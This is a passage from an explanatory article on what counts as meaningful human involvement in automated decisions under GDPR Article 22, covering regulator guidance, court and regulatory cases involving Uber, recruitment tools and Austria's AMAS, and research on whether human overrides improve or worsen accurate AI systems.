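| Timing | Before the decision applies to the person | Before it applies, while change is possible | Before the output takes effect, with enough time to review | No separate rule in the definition |
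| Records | Degree and stage of involvement, in the impact assessment | How the human was involved in the decision | Every override, and decision logs | None in the definition |

### Does the reviewer have to judge as well as the system?

None of the legal tests requires the reviewer to improve on the AI's score. The word "competence" causes confusion because it can mean either understanding the score or being able to improve on it, at least on some files that the reviewer can recognise.

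The British and Californian criteria are about understanding. The Working Party's "competence to change the decision" can be read either way, but nothing in its guidelines suggests that the reviewer has to match the system's accuracy. Only the EDPS asks the reviewer to improve decisions, because it defines meaningful oversight in terms of better decisions. An officer could meet that standard with a few well-chosen overrides, without being the better judge overall.

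The two abilities are connected. An officer who knows that the system is unreliable for people who recently became self-employed will look harder at their files, and the ICO's requirement to understand "limitations" seems intended to encourage this. But knowing that a score is unreliable doesn't give the officer a better estimate, and the officer's own estimate may be just as uncertain as the system's, or more so.

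The EDPS comes close to admitting the difficulty when it observes that people often have no natural baseline for assessing a credit score independently, and suggests that overseeing one effectively may require expertise in finance. It also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Most of the EDPS's remedies, such as training, clearer explanations and simpler models, help the loan officer understand the score but do not necessarily make him better at predicting who will repay.

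There is still a reasonable case for requiring that reviews improve decisions. If a review never makes a decision better, it is hard to see how it protects the customer from a wrong refusal. Without this requirement, a bank could train its officers well, give them full authority and pay for careful reading, yet leave customers as exposed to the system's errors as before.

But such a requirement would be difficult to apply. Suppose two officers each handle 1,000 files and grant ten loans against the system's recommendation. The bank again earns 400 euros on each repaid loan and loses 3,600 euros on each default. All ten of the first officer's customers repay, so the bank gains 4,000 euros. Eight of the second officer's customers repay and two default, so the bank loses 4,000 euros. Both officers might fully satisfy the ICO's criteria, even though only the first improved the bank's results.

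The difference could easily be luck. If each of these customers had a 90% chance of repaying, independently of the others, all ten would repay about 35% of the time and exactly two would default about 19% of the time. A court could hardly make the legal status of 1,000 decisions depend on that. The bank also has to know whether Article 22 applies before it decides on the loans, but it would only learn whether the customers repaid years later, when the loans had ended.

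Under a strict version of the requirement, a bank with a good enough system also could not keep its decisions outside Article 22, because it could find nobody able to improve on them. Some people might welcome that, since the bank would then need one of the legal grounds and have to offer the safeguards. But neither the Working Party nor the ICO has proposed it, and both assume that a suitable employee can make the involvement meaningful.

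### The officer who reads everything and agrees

Suppose the loan officer reads the customer's whole application, including her payslips and her letter to the bank. He knows how the score works and for whom it is unreliable, and she is not one of those people. He finds nothing that the system missed. He would have granted the loan on his own judgment, but he knows from the bank's records that the score predicts repayment better than he does, so he confirms the refusal. He does the same on nearly every file.

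The officer meets most of the requirements. He has the authority to grant the loan, reviews the file before the customer gets an answer, and understands the system. He also meets the Dutch requirement, because he has looked at all the relevant data, including information outside the score. If he notes what he examined and why he agreed, the bank has its record.

The Working Party excludes people who apply profiles "without any actual influence on the result", and the ICO wants the review to have "actual impact on the outcome", but it is unclear what "actual" requires. The more natural test is whether the review could have changed the outcome. If it must have done so, the officer fails on every file where he agrees, as would any reviewer, however independent, and human involvement would count only when it ended in an override. The ICO cannot have meant this, since its rule on timing is there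 so that a human *can* exercise real influence and change the decision "where appropriate".

Whether the officer's involvement counts depends on what he would have done if the file had looked different. If he would have granted the loan had the payslips shown twice the income that the system used, his reading mattered, even though it left this customer's refusal in place. If he would have followed the score whatever he found, he is a rubber stamp, however carefully he read. The regulators' criteria point towards this standard, but none states it directly, and a note that he "reviewed the file and agreed" would not show that he met it. The bank would need to record what could have changed his mind, or test him with files that contain a planted error. The Dutch draft suggested such tests, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*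 (2025), and the EDPS checklist includes them too.

His reason for agreeing is harder to classify. The EDPS objects when a reviewer accepts an output mainly because it came from an automated system. The officer accepts it because the bank has measured how often the system is right, which is a better reason. But he still relies heavily on the recommendation, so the EDPS would have the bank presume that the decision is automated. The UK's instruction on profiling also counts against him, because the score has outweighed his own view of the customer. The ICO does not say whether a good track record makes this reliance more acceptable. In California, the reviewer must have authority to decide based on his analysis of the output and other information. It is unclear whether that analysis may consist largely of concluding that the score is more trustworthy than his own judgment.

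His agreement rate does not settle the matter either. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers exercised their own judgement. No regulator has set a maximum agreement rate, and one would be difficult to choose, because a perfect reviewer of a system that is right 97% of the time would agree with it on 97% of files. The EDPS also warns in its checklist that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly is not fit for use, so an organisation that follows this advice should expect few overrides.

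The guidance also does not cover instructions that limit when officers may override the system. If its records show that overrides usually turn out badly, a careful bank might well want to allow them only when the file contains a fact that the system did not have. This would keep the overrides most likely to help, but it would also reduce the officer's discretion, which is one of the ICO's criteria. The ICO does not say how much discretion an officer can lose before his involvement stops counting.

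The EDPS checklist covers disputes between a reviewer and a system that is highly confident in its output. It recommends a documented tie-breaking procedure, with escalation to senior management if necessary, but does not specify which should prevail. If the bank's managers always side with the score without opening the file, the officer can no longer change the decision, and the human involvement is not meaningful despite his careful reading and their signature.

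## How have real reviewers fared against the test?

Courts and regulators have rarely looked closely at what a human reviewer did. The main cases concern work rather than lending, but most of the reviewers in them were employees who, much like the loan officer, were supposed to check software's assessment of a person.

### Uber's investigators in Kraków

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. The drivers wanted the data and reasoning behind decisions that affected their work, including the closure of their accounts. How much the companies had to explain depended largely on whether those decisions were solely automated.

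Uber's software flagged possible fraud, and Uber argued that its Risk team in Kraków, Poland, then investigated each case manually. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, the court held that Uber had not shown this review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures showing that the team contacted drivers after the first warning and temporary block, then used those conversations to decide whether to close their accounts permanently.

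The lower court had accepted Uber's human review, and the appeal judges overturned its decision on this point, as Fountain Court (2023) notes. (Fountain Court is the chambers of Jacob Turner, a barrister who assisted the drivers' lawyer.)

The judges found only that Uber had failed to show that the work of the investigators in Kraków mattered, not that the investigators were careless. Uber would probably have lost even if an investigator had studied every file but left no record of it.

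The number of signals the team dismissed might have helped Uber, because a team that clears 150 of 1,000 flagged drivers is not simply accepting the software's judgment. A low number would have proved little, since even careful investigators rarely disagree with accurate software. Records of conversations with drivers are then better evidence, because a driver may be able to explain something the software could not know.

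The court upheld three drivers' information requests but not a fourth's, according to a law firm's note, BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and, in general terms, how it weighted them. A court later found that Uber had not complied for two drivers, and the drivers' union ADCU put the penalties at 584,000 euros in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

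In 2021, the district court in the Ola litigation found that Article 22 covered decisions about the company's drivers. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers subject to automated decision-making (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). On appeal, the court also treated Ola's fraud probability scores as automated decisions. As in SCHUFA, the decision was a calculation, so the Ola case shows less than Uber's about what a reviewer has to do.

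### Accounts that Uber's software closed

The Dutch data protection authority later examined deactivations at Uber and found that no human had reviewed them. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision, which concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud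 or when customers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

The authority found that Uber had violated the prohibition in Article 22. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the reason as "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The authority also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, but no court has given a final decision yet.

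Uber had argued in its defence in Amsterdam that people investigated every fraud signal. The Dutch authority's finding can be true even if they did. Both official summaries mention only temporary deactivation for suspected fraud, but both temporary and permanent deactivation for low ratings. This would fit a process in which the software blocked a driver immediately and the Risk team reviewed the case afterwards. The team might then have had some say in whether the driver came back, but could not have prevented the loss of income in the meantime.

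A bank would have the same problem if its software froze a customer's credit line on suspicion of fraud and an officer reviewed the case three days later. If the freeze significantly affected the customer during those three days, the bank would need a legal ground for the freeze itself.

### The manager who studies only the green candidates

In March 2026 the UK's ICO published findings from more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. The employers' tools typically analysed written applications and skills tests and gave each candidate a "fit" score. The recruiter chose how much weight the tool gave to qualities such as adaptability or resourcefulness.

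Most of the employers believed that these tools only supported human decisions. They required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. The ICO concludes in *Meaningful human involvement*, the report's section on reviewers, that the employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

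The report illustrates this with a manager who can see each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. She has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked to reject each one.

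The same manager therefore takes part meaningfully in some decisions and not in others, because the legal test applies to each candidate's decision separately. Her training, authority and software are the same throughout, but she considers the person's answers in green applications and not in red ones. She learns nothing about a red application by reading a green one carefully.

An average review time can hide how little time rejected candidates get. Suppose a manager spends 12 minutes on each of 20 green candidates and 15 seconds on each of 80 red ones. Her average is 2.6 minutes per candidate, which might look like a brief but real review, even though four fifths of the candidates received practically none. An employer would have to measure the time spent on rejected candidates separately to find out whether its review was real, and even that would not show what the manager was thinking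 about.

The hiring manager also puts her effort in the wrong place. In 1992 the European Commission wanted human attention to go to applicants with negative scores, but she studies the applicants the software favours and relies on the score for the rest. This makes commercial sense because an employer with one vacancy needs to find a good candidate and loses little by overlooking another, but the rejected candidate suffers most of the harm from the mistake.

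If the scores are accurate, the manager is also using her time sensibly, because she will probably find more suitable people in an hour with the green applications than in an hour with the red ones. The ICO did not consider whether this could justify the glance, and its conclusion does not depend on how good the scores are. The ICO wants every candidate to have either meaningful human involvement or the legal safeguards for automated decisions, such as the chance to contest the result. An employer may therefore let accurate software reject people, provided it treats the rejections as automated decisions.

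The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely, with no human review.

The report also gives an example of sufficient review, in which a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, weighs the tool's recommendations, and can consult other material such as CVs before deciding. The ICO does not mention how often this recruiter disagrees with the tool. A loan officer who worked this way would presumably pass too. If he read the borderline files properly but approved refusals for customers far below the threshold without doing so, those customers would be in the same position as the red candidates.

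### The Austrian job counsellors

The longest dispute about a reviewer's role concerned a system that never went into mandatory use. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing it in 2016 and called it AMAS, from the German for "labour market opportunities assistance system". It estimated how likely a job seeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used ten kinds of data, including age group, sex, education, health impairments, care duties and previous career.

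AMAS then placed the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects, which affected the help on offer. People with medium prospects could receive intensive support of every kind, while those with low prospects could receive most measures but not expensive specialised training.

A counsellor was supposed to treat the result as a starting point, discuss it with the job seeker and then decide on the group. The counsellor had to record any disagreement the job seeker had with the counsellor's assessment. AMAS left out things that a conversation might reveal, such as motivation, addiction, debts and housing problems.

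In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system from January 2021 unless the employment service could identify a suitable legal basis. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave counsellors the final decision, but objected that nobody outside the employment service could enforce them and that some decisions might still be based on the profile alone. It also argued that shorter consultations would lead counsellors to adopt the calculated value routinely.

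The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention. It treated the question of whether hurried counsellors would routinely follow the system as a separate matter of how the service supervised its staff. Under that approach, an organisation could keep its decisions outside Article 22 by writing good instructions, even if its employees had no time to follow them.

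The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the highest administrative court, rejected this in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. It reasoned that the lender in SCHUFA had also made the final decision, but the score was still a decision in its own right. The same could be true of AMAS if it decisively determined a job seeker's group. Training and guidelines might show that counsellors did not adopt the result unquestioningly, so that the grouping did not depend exclusively on AMAS, but AMAS could still have been decisive.

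The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back because the lower court had made no findings about which other factors counsellors considered, or how much these counted. Those findings were crucial, since the judges saw nothing in the statute on the employment service that would authorise AMAS as an automated decision.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again decided in favour of the employment service. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* quotes the court's finding that the counsellors' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". A personal interview always came before the assessment. Counsellors had to correct the calculated value where their own assessment differed, and the software could not overwrite their correction.

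Counsellors who doubted a result also had help. Each classification came with an explanation, and someone in every regional office could check whether the result was plausible. Training covered the factors that AMAS ignored or recorded crudely. It recorded education on a three-level scale, for example, so counsellors had to ask about a person's actual qualifications. The slides in *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), from the German e-government centre NEGZ, describe the system's result as a second opinion and mention monitoring to detect counsellors who adopted it routinely.

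The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to follow algorithmic recommendations without using their discretion. The court answered that there were "no indications" that counsellors would treat AMAS as decisive despite their instructions and the controls. A lack of evidence about what reviewers did counted in the employment service's favour in Vienna, although it had counted against Uber in Amsterdam. However, the service had described its safeguards in far more detail than Uber had described the work of its Risk team.

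The Amsterdam judges also examined deactivations that had already happened, whereas the Austrian court considered a system that a ban had stopped before its general introduction. The Austrian court could test the design of the review and look for signs of trouble, but it could not observe thousands of ordinary consultations. A pilot had started in late 2018, but the evidence PPC Land reports consists of rules, training and controls, with no figure for how often counsellors corrected the value. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that such a review works, though it is good authority on how to organise one.

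Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. The victory came too late for the employment service, which had already had to delete the data. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the project is over, so nobody will find out whether the counsellors would have kept correcting the system after a few years of busy work.

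### Has a court judged a diligent reviewer who agreed?

None of these decisions concerned a reviewer who examined each case properly and followed the system because it was the better judge. Uber failed once because there was no reviewer and once because it could not prove its team's work, and the British managers rushed their reviews of the people they rejected. The Austrian counsellors passed because they had the power to disagree and information that the system lacked. Nobody had to decide whether any of these reviewers were less accurate than the software.

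*Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, which compares these and other national cases, concludes that nominal review fails where it amounts to rubber-stamping "without interpretive criteria or authority to deviate". The loan officer who reads everything and agrees has both, since he knows what would make him depart from the score and the bank lets him do so. That wording describes a reviewer whom the organisation has not equipped, and it was probably never meant for one who is well equipped but has little to correct.

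It is not surprising that no court has yet heard a case about a diligent officer who defers to the score. An applicant who is refused cannot see whether the officer read her file, so she has no grounds to think the review was careless and little reason to sue. Regulators tend to investigate after complaints or where they suspect a widespread problem, so they find the worst reviews first. A bank that had to defend a diligent officer would prefer to talk about his training, his powers and the time he spent, because arguing that he was right to defer to the score would mean admitting how strongly he relied on it.

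He would not fare the same under all the existing decisions. He resembles the recruiter in the ICO's favourable example, who weighs every application. The ICO does not mention that recruiter's agreement rate. In the Amsterdam case, good records of his work would have answered the objection that the review was symbolic.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's reasoning is more dangerous for him, because the court accepted that a system's result might be decisive even if a reviewer questions it. That describes an officer who looks for reasons to depart from the score, finds none and refuses the loan because the score is low. The Austrian judges did not have to decide such a case, because the lower court later found that AMAS was not decisive. A bank whose system predicts repayment better than its staff would find it much harder to obtain that finding.

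## Does a human check make a more accurate system better or worse?

A reviewer changes the outcome only when he overrides the system, so the loan officer's effect on accuracy depends on how many recommendations he reverses and how often he is right to reverse them.

### The arithmetic of overrides

A recommendation counts as correct if it is to lend to someone who would repay or to refuse someone who would default. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *o* the share of all cases in which the officer overrides the system, and *q* the share of those overrides in which the system was wrong.

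In a yes-or-no decision, reversing a wrong answer always gives a right one, and reversing a right answer always gives a wrong one. The officer's overrides therefore add *oq* to the accuracy and subtract *o*(1 − *q*), so that:

Final accuracy = *a* + *o*(2*q* − 1)

The second term is positive only if *q* is greater than one half, so overrides help only if the system was wrong in most of the cases the officer chose to override.

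A system that is 95% accurate makes 50 errors in 1,000 applications. If the officer catches 30 of them but also reverses 95 of the 950 correct recommendations, the final decisions contain the 20 errors he missed and the 95 he introduced. That total of 115 is more than twice as many as the system made alone. In the formula, *o* is 0.125 and *q* is 30/125, or 0.24, so accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%. He would break even with 30 wrong reversals, which means leaving about 97% of the correct recommendations unchanged.

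This officer catches 60% of the system's errors and wrongly reverses only 10% of its correct recommendations, so he is not obviously bad at his job. The table shows the results per 1,000 cases if both rates stay the same while the bank changes its system.

| System's accuracy | Errors without review | Errors he catches | Correct decisions he reverses | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 160 |
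| 90% | 100 | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 99 | 103 |

The reviewer improves the weakest system and makes the other three worse. His checks reduce accuracy once the system is right more than about 86% of the time, because there are then too few errors for him to correct and too many correct decisions for him to wrongly override. In practice, he would probably override less often once he learned how accurate the system was. That would limit the damage, but he would probably also catch fewer of the remaining errors.

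The formula also shows that an agreement rate alone can't tell us whether an officer's overrides raise or lower accuracy. If two officers each agree with the system on 98% of files, the one who is right in 90% of his overrides raises accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while the one who is right in 30% lowers it by 0.8 points.

However, the formula counts all errors as equally serious, which a bank does not. On the earlier figures, the bank gains 400 euros on a repaid loan and loses 3,600 on a default. To break even, an officer who grants loans that the system would refuse must be right nine times out of ten, while one who stops loans that the system would grant needs to be right only one time in ten. A bank that looks only at its own profits would therefore want officers to reverse approvals quite freely and refusals very rarely. The European Commission wanted the opposite in 1992, when it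 sought a second look at refusals.

### What experiments have found

To find out whether a human check improves a system, researchers have to compare the accuracy of the system alone with the accuracy of the system and the human together. Many studies report that AI helps people make better decisions, but that result doesn't show whether the human check helps. For example, a doctor might be right 70% of the time alone and 80% of the time with a system that would be right 90% of the time by itself. The doctor does better with the system, but the two together are less accurate than the system alone.

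*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than the human alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

That average covers two opposite results. The human and AI together beat either one alone by 0.46 when the human was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the loan officer does.

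One set of experiments in the analysis produced both results with the same design. When participants tried to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When the task was to classify images of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but participants were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help.

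If participants overrode the AI on, say, a fifth of the hotel reviews, then by the formula a loss of four percentage points means that they were right in only 40% of their overrides. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that the better people are at a task, the better they are at judging when to trust themselves. Part of the pattern would appear even if this were wrong, because a better system leaves fewer errors for anyone to correct.

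Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as large language models, with an almost entirely new set of studies. Humans and AI together again did better than humans alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

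Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, which is a more serious limitation. The finding that people working with AI do worse than the better of the two alone rests on this minority, which may differ from the rest. The estimated loss also shrinks to 0.20 without eight experiments that had unusual results. And comparing against the better of the two slightly favours the baseline, since the human or the AI may come out ahead partly by luck. These points make the size of the loss doubtful, but they give little reason to expect that an average review improves a better system. In medicine, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 52 clinical studies. It found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the team rarely achieves all it could in principle.

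### Judges who override a risk score

Volunteers in an experiment have less experience than professionals and less reason to take care. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined real decisions by bail judges in a large American city about which defendants to release before trial. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention, and the judges could override it for any reason.

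The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain. By law, their one aim was to release most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new offences.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with those at lowest risk. They matched the release rates because anyone who releases more people will see more of them miss court or reoffend. A judge would therefore do worse in this comparison for picking the wrong people to release, but not simply for being more lenient than the algorithm.

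On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% overrode it no more accurately than if they had chosen at random. But 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, which the average does not show.

Luck is a smaller problem here than for the two loan officers who each made ten overrides. The judges handled an average of about 610 cases each, or roughly 110 overrides at the overall rate, and the researchers allowed for sampling error. It would still be hard to identify the good judges from their backgrounds. They resembled the others in age, politics and experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

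### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better system

The bail study shows how accurate the judges' overrides were, but not how the same judges would have decided without a recommendation. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) could compare radiologists' assessments with and without AI predictions because they controlled what each person saw. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw the AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the image.

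The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the predictions improved their assessments when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and worsened them when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that fit this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If a shadow on the image misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement confirms little. A loan officer who counts missed payments twice, once through the score and once in his own judgment, makes the second mistake.

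The study also estimates how well the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own assessments could perform if combined perfectly. It measures performance as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease receives a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI alone reached 0.85, and the best possible combination reached 0.88. The radiologists therefore had something to add, but most could not combine it with the AI's prediction. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists learned to do this, it would usually be better to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it.

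### Doctors with and without language models

Large language models can now compete with doctors at diagnosis. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study at Harvard and a Boston hospital in which an OpenAI model outperformed two experienced physicians on real emergency cases, using only the health records available at the time. This raises the question of what a doctor's check adds to such a model.

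In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave each of 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

This looks like a success until one works out the model's own score from the study's counts. The model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians gave the right answer in 31 cases where it was wrong, but a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right. Compared with simply accepting the model's answers, the physicians' final decisions lost 36 correct answers, or about five percentage points. (The formula for yes-or-no decisions does not apply exactly here, since a physician could reject one wrong option and choose another.)

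In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the model's correct one. Most of the loss therefore came from trusting the model too little. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician started with a correct answer and the model was wrong, the physician switched to the model's answer, usually because its citations seemed to support it. The study used Llama 4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers. On a separate benchmark, the same system answered 93% of questions correctly with the stronger GPT-5, which would leave physicians fewer errors to correct.

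Doctors have done better in other trials. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave clinicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with theirs and pointed out disagreements. Among the 70 clinicians in the trial, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% for those who used only conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, but the difference between it and the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant, so their involvement may have reduced accuracy slightly or not at all.

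An earlier trial, in 2024, found a much larger gap on the same cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians in that trial scored 76% with an ordinary language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. How people work with the AI therefore seems to matter, although the two trials had different participants and the later one used a specially designed system.

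There is also some evidence that human input can improve on AI alone. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* summarises a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which found that input from physicians improved the diagnoses of generative AI models in complex cases. The study's limitations, according to the summary, were its small number of cases and the clinicians' limited experience. The result is consistent with the arithmetic, because physicians who are less accurate on average can still raise accuracy by contributing a useful idea in a difficult case.

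In treatment decisions after a stroke, doctors with the least expertise tend to gain the most from AI. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that non-specialists' accuracy rose from 60% to about 85% with AI support, while expert specialists showed no significant gain. An organisation that tests its AI with inexperienced staff will therefore see a large improvement but may learn little about whether those staff can correct the AI.

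In an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to correct its errors will probably make care worse, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They rely partly on the 2024 meta-analysis. The Medical Economics article also compares the situation to chess, where teams of humans and computers were once stronger than computers alone but had lost that advantage by 2017.

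Chess is a favourable test for a computer because it can see the whole board and nobody disputes who won. Most of the medical evidence comes from written or simulated cases, as Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge, and these also contain everything the AI needs to know. One co-author runs an AI health company, and another has investments in that company and in OpenAI. The essay's conclusion is well supported for tasks of this kind, but less certain where the doctor can examine the patient and find something that is not in the record.

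### When the system corrects the reviewer

All these studies need a standard for the right answer, and experts usually supply it. If the system is better than the experts, the standard may be wrong.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on theoretical physics. Experts contributed 50 unpublished research problems, each with a definite answer that solutions could be checked against. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the internet and software tools, solved 49 of the 50.

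Astra's score seemed lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong for differing from the experts' solutions. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in those solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, all of these answers were right.

If the experts had been reviewers with the power to override, they would have replaced correct answers with wrong ones. The records would also have counted each of these overrides as a successful correction, because answers were judged against the expert's solution. The reviewer's *q* would have appeared to be 1 on those problems when it was actually 0.

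The physicists discovered their mistakes because they could repeat the calculation. A loan officer who refuses a customer the system would have accepted never learns whether that customer would have repaid. The physicists' method can also miss an error that the expert and the AI both make, because disagreement is what prompts people to check an answer.

Faulty answer keys can greatly distort test results. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of advanced academic knowledge. An audit of 98 rejected questions attributed 86 to errors in the benchmark, four to the grading and eight to the model. Without the faulty questions, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%. Removing questions that a model has mostly failed is bound to raise its score, but the audit suggests that the original score mainly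 reflected human mistakes.

### Facts that the system never received

Even a reviewer who is less accurate than the system may improve the result by using information the system lacks, but the more accurate the system is, the stronger that information must be to justify overruling it.

If a system is right 95% of the time, the odds that any one recommendation is right are 19 to 1. For an override to be more likely right than wrong, the officer needs a fact that is more than 19 times as common in files where the system is wrong as in files where it is right. For a system that is 80% accurate, four times would be enough. (This assumes that the system is about as reliable on this file as on others.)

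Some facts easily meet the stricter standard, such as proof that the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name. An employer's letter confirming a new permanent job might meet it if the system has only last year's income. A good impression at an interview almost certainly doesn't, because many people who default also make a good impression.

Such facts helped modestly in the radiology experiment, where access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought radiologists' assessments about 4% closer to the standard. In the bail study, the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm handled the information it used much as the other judges did, so their advantage seems to have come from information it did not use. In a survey, these judges reported paying far more attention than the others to defendants' mental health, drug problems and financial resources.

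But the other judges had extra information too, and most of them used it badly. They put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, and too much on out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. They also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain people with low risk scores, but misconduct did not detectably fall. So a reviewer who looks beyond the score can make decisions worse if he cannot tell which facts matter.

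A reviewer's confidence does not reliably show whether an override is right either, so a rule that allowed overrides only when the reviewer felt sure would still let bad ones through. In a randomised trial with 76 physicians, *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) found that AI assistance improved diagnoses, but that physicians who used it were more often highly confident when they were wrong.

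A reviewer can also improve on the system in unusual cases, because a system that is accurate overall may be poor on a small group. Suppose 50 of the bank's 1,000 applicants have recently become self-employed, and the system makes 20 of its 50 errors on them. It is 60% accurate for this group, compared with about 97% for everyone else. An officer who is right 70% of the time could decide these 50 files himself and make 15 errors instead of 20. Total errors would fall from 50 to 45, even though he would be a much worse judge than the system on the other 950 files.

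The reviewer has to know in advance which group to take over, and he has to judge that group more accurately than the system does. If his accuracy on the self-employed were 55%, he would add errors.

*TheoPhysEval* contains a small example of how missing information can limit an AI. The one problem that Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other AI in the test solved it either. Chandra and colleagues point out that the person who writes such a problem starts from the equation, and so has information that the solver lacks.

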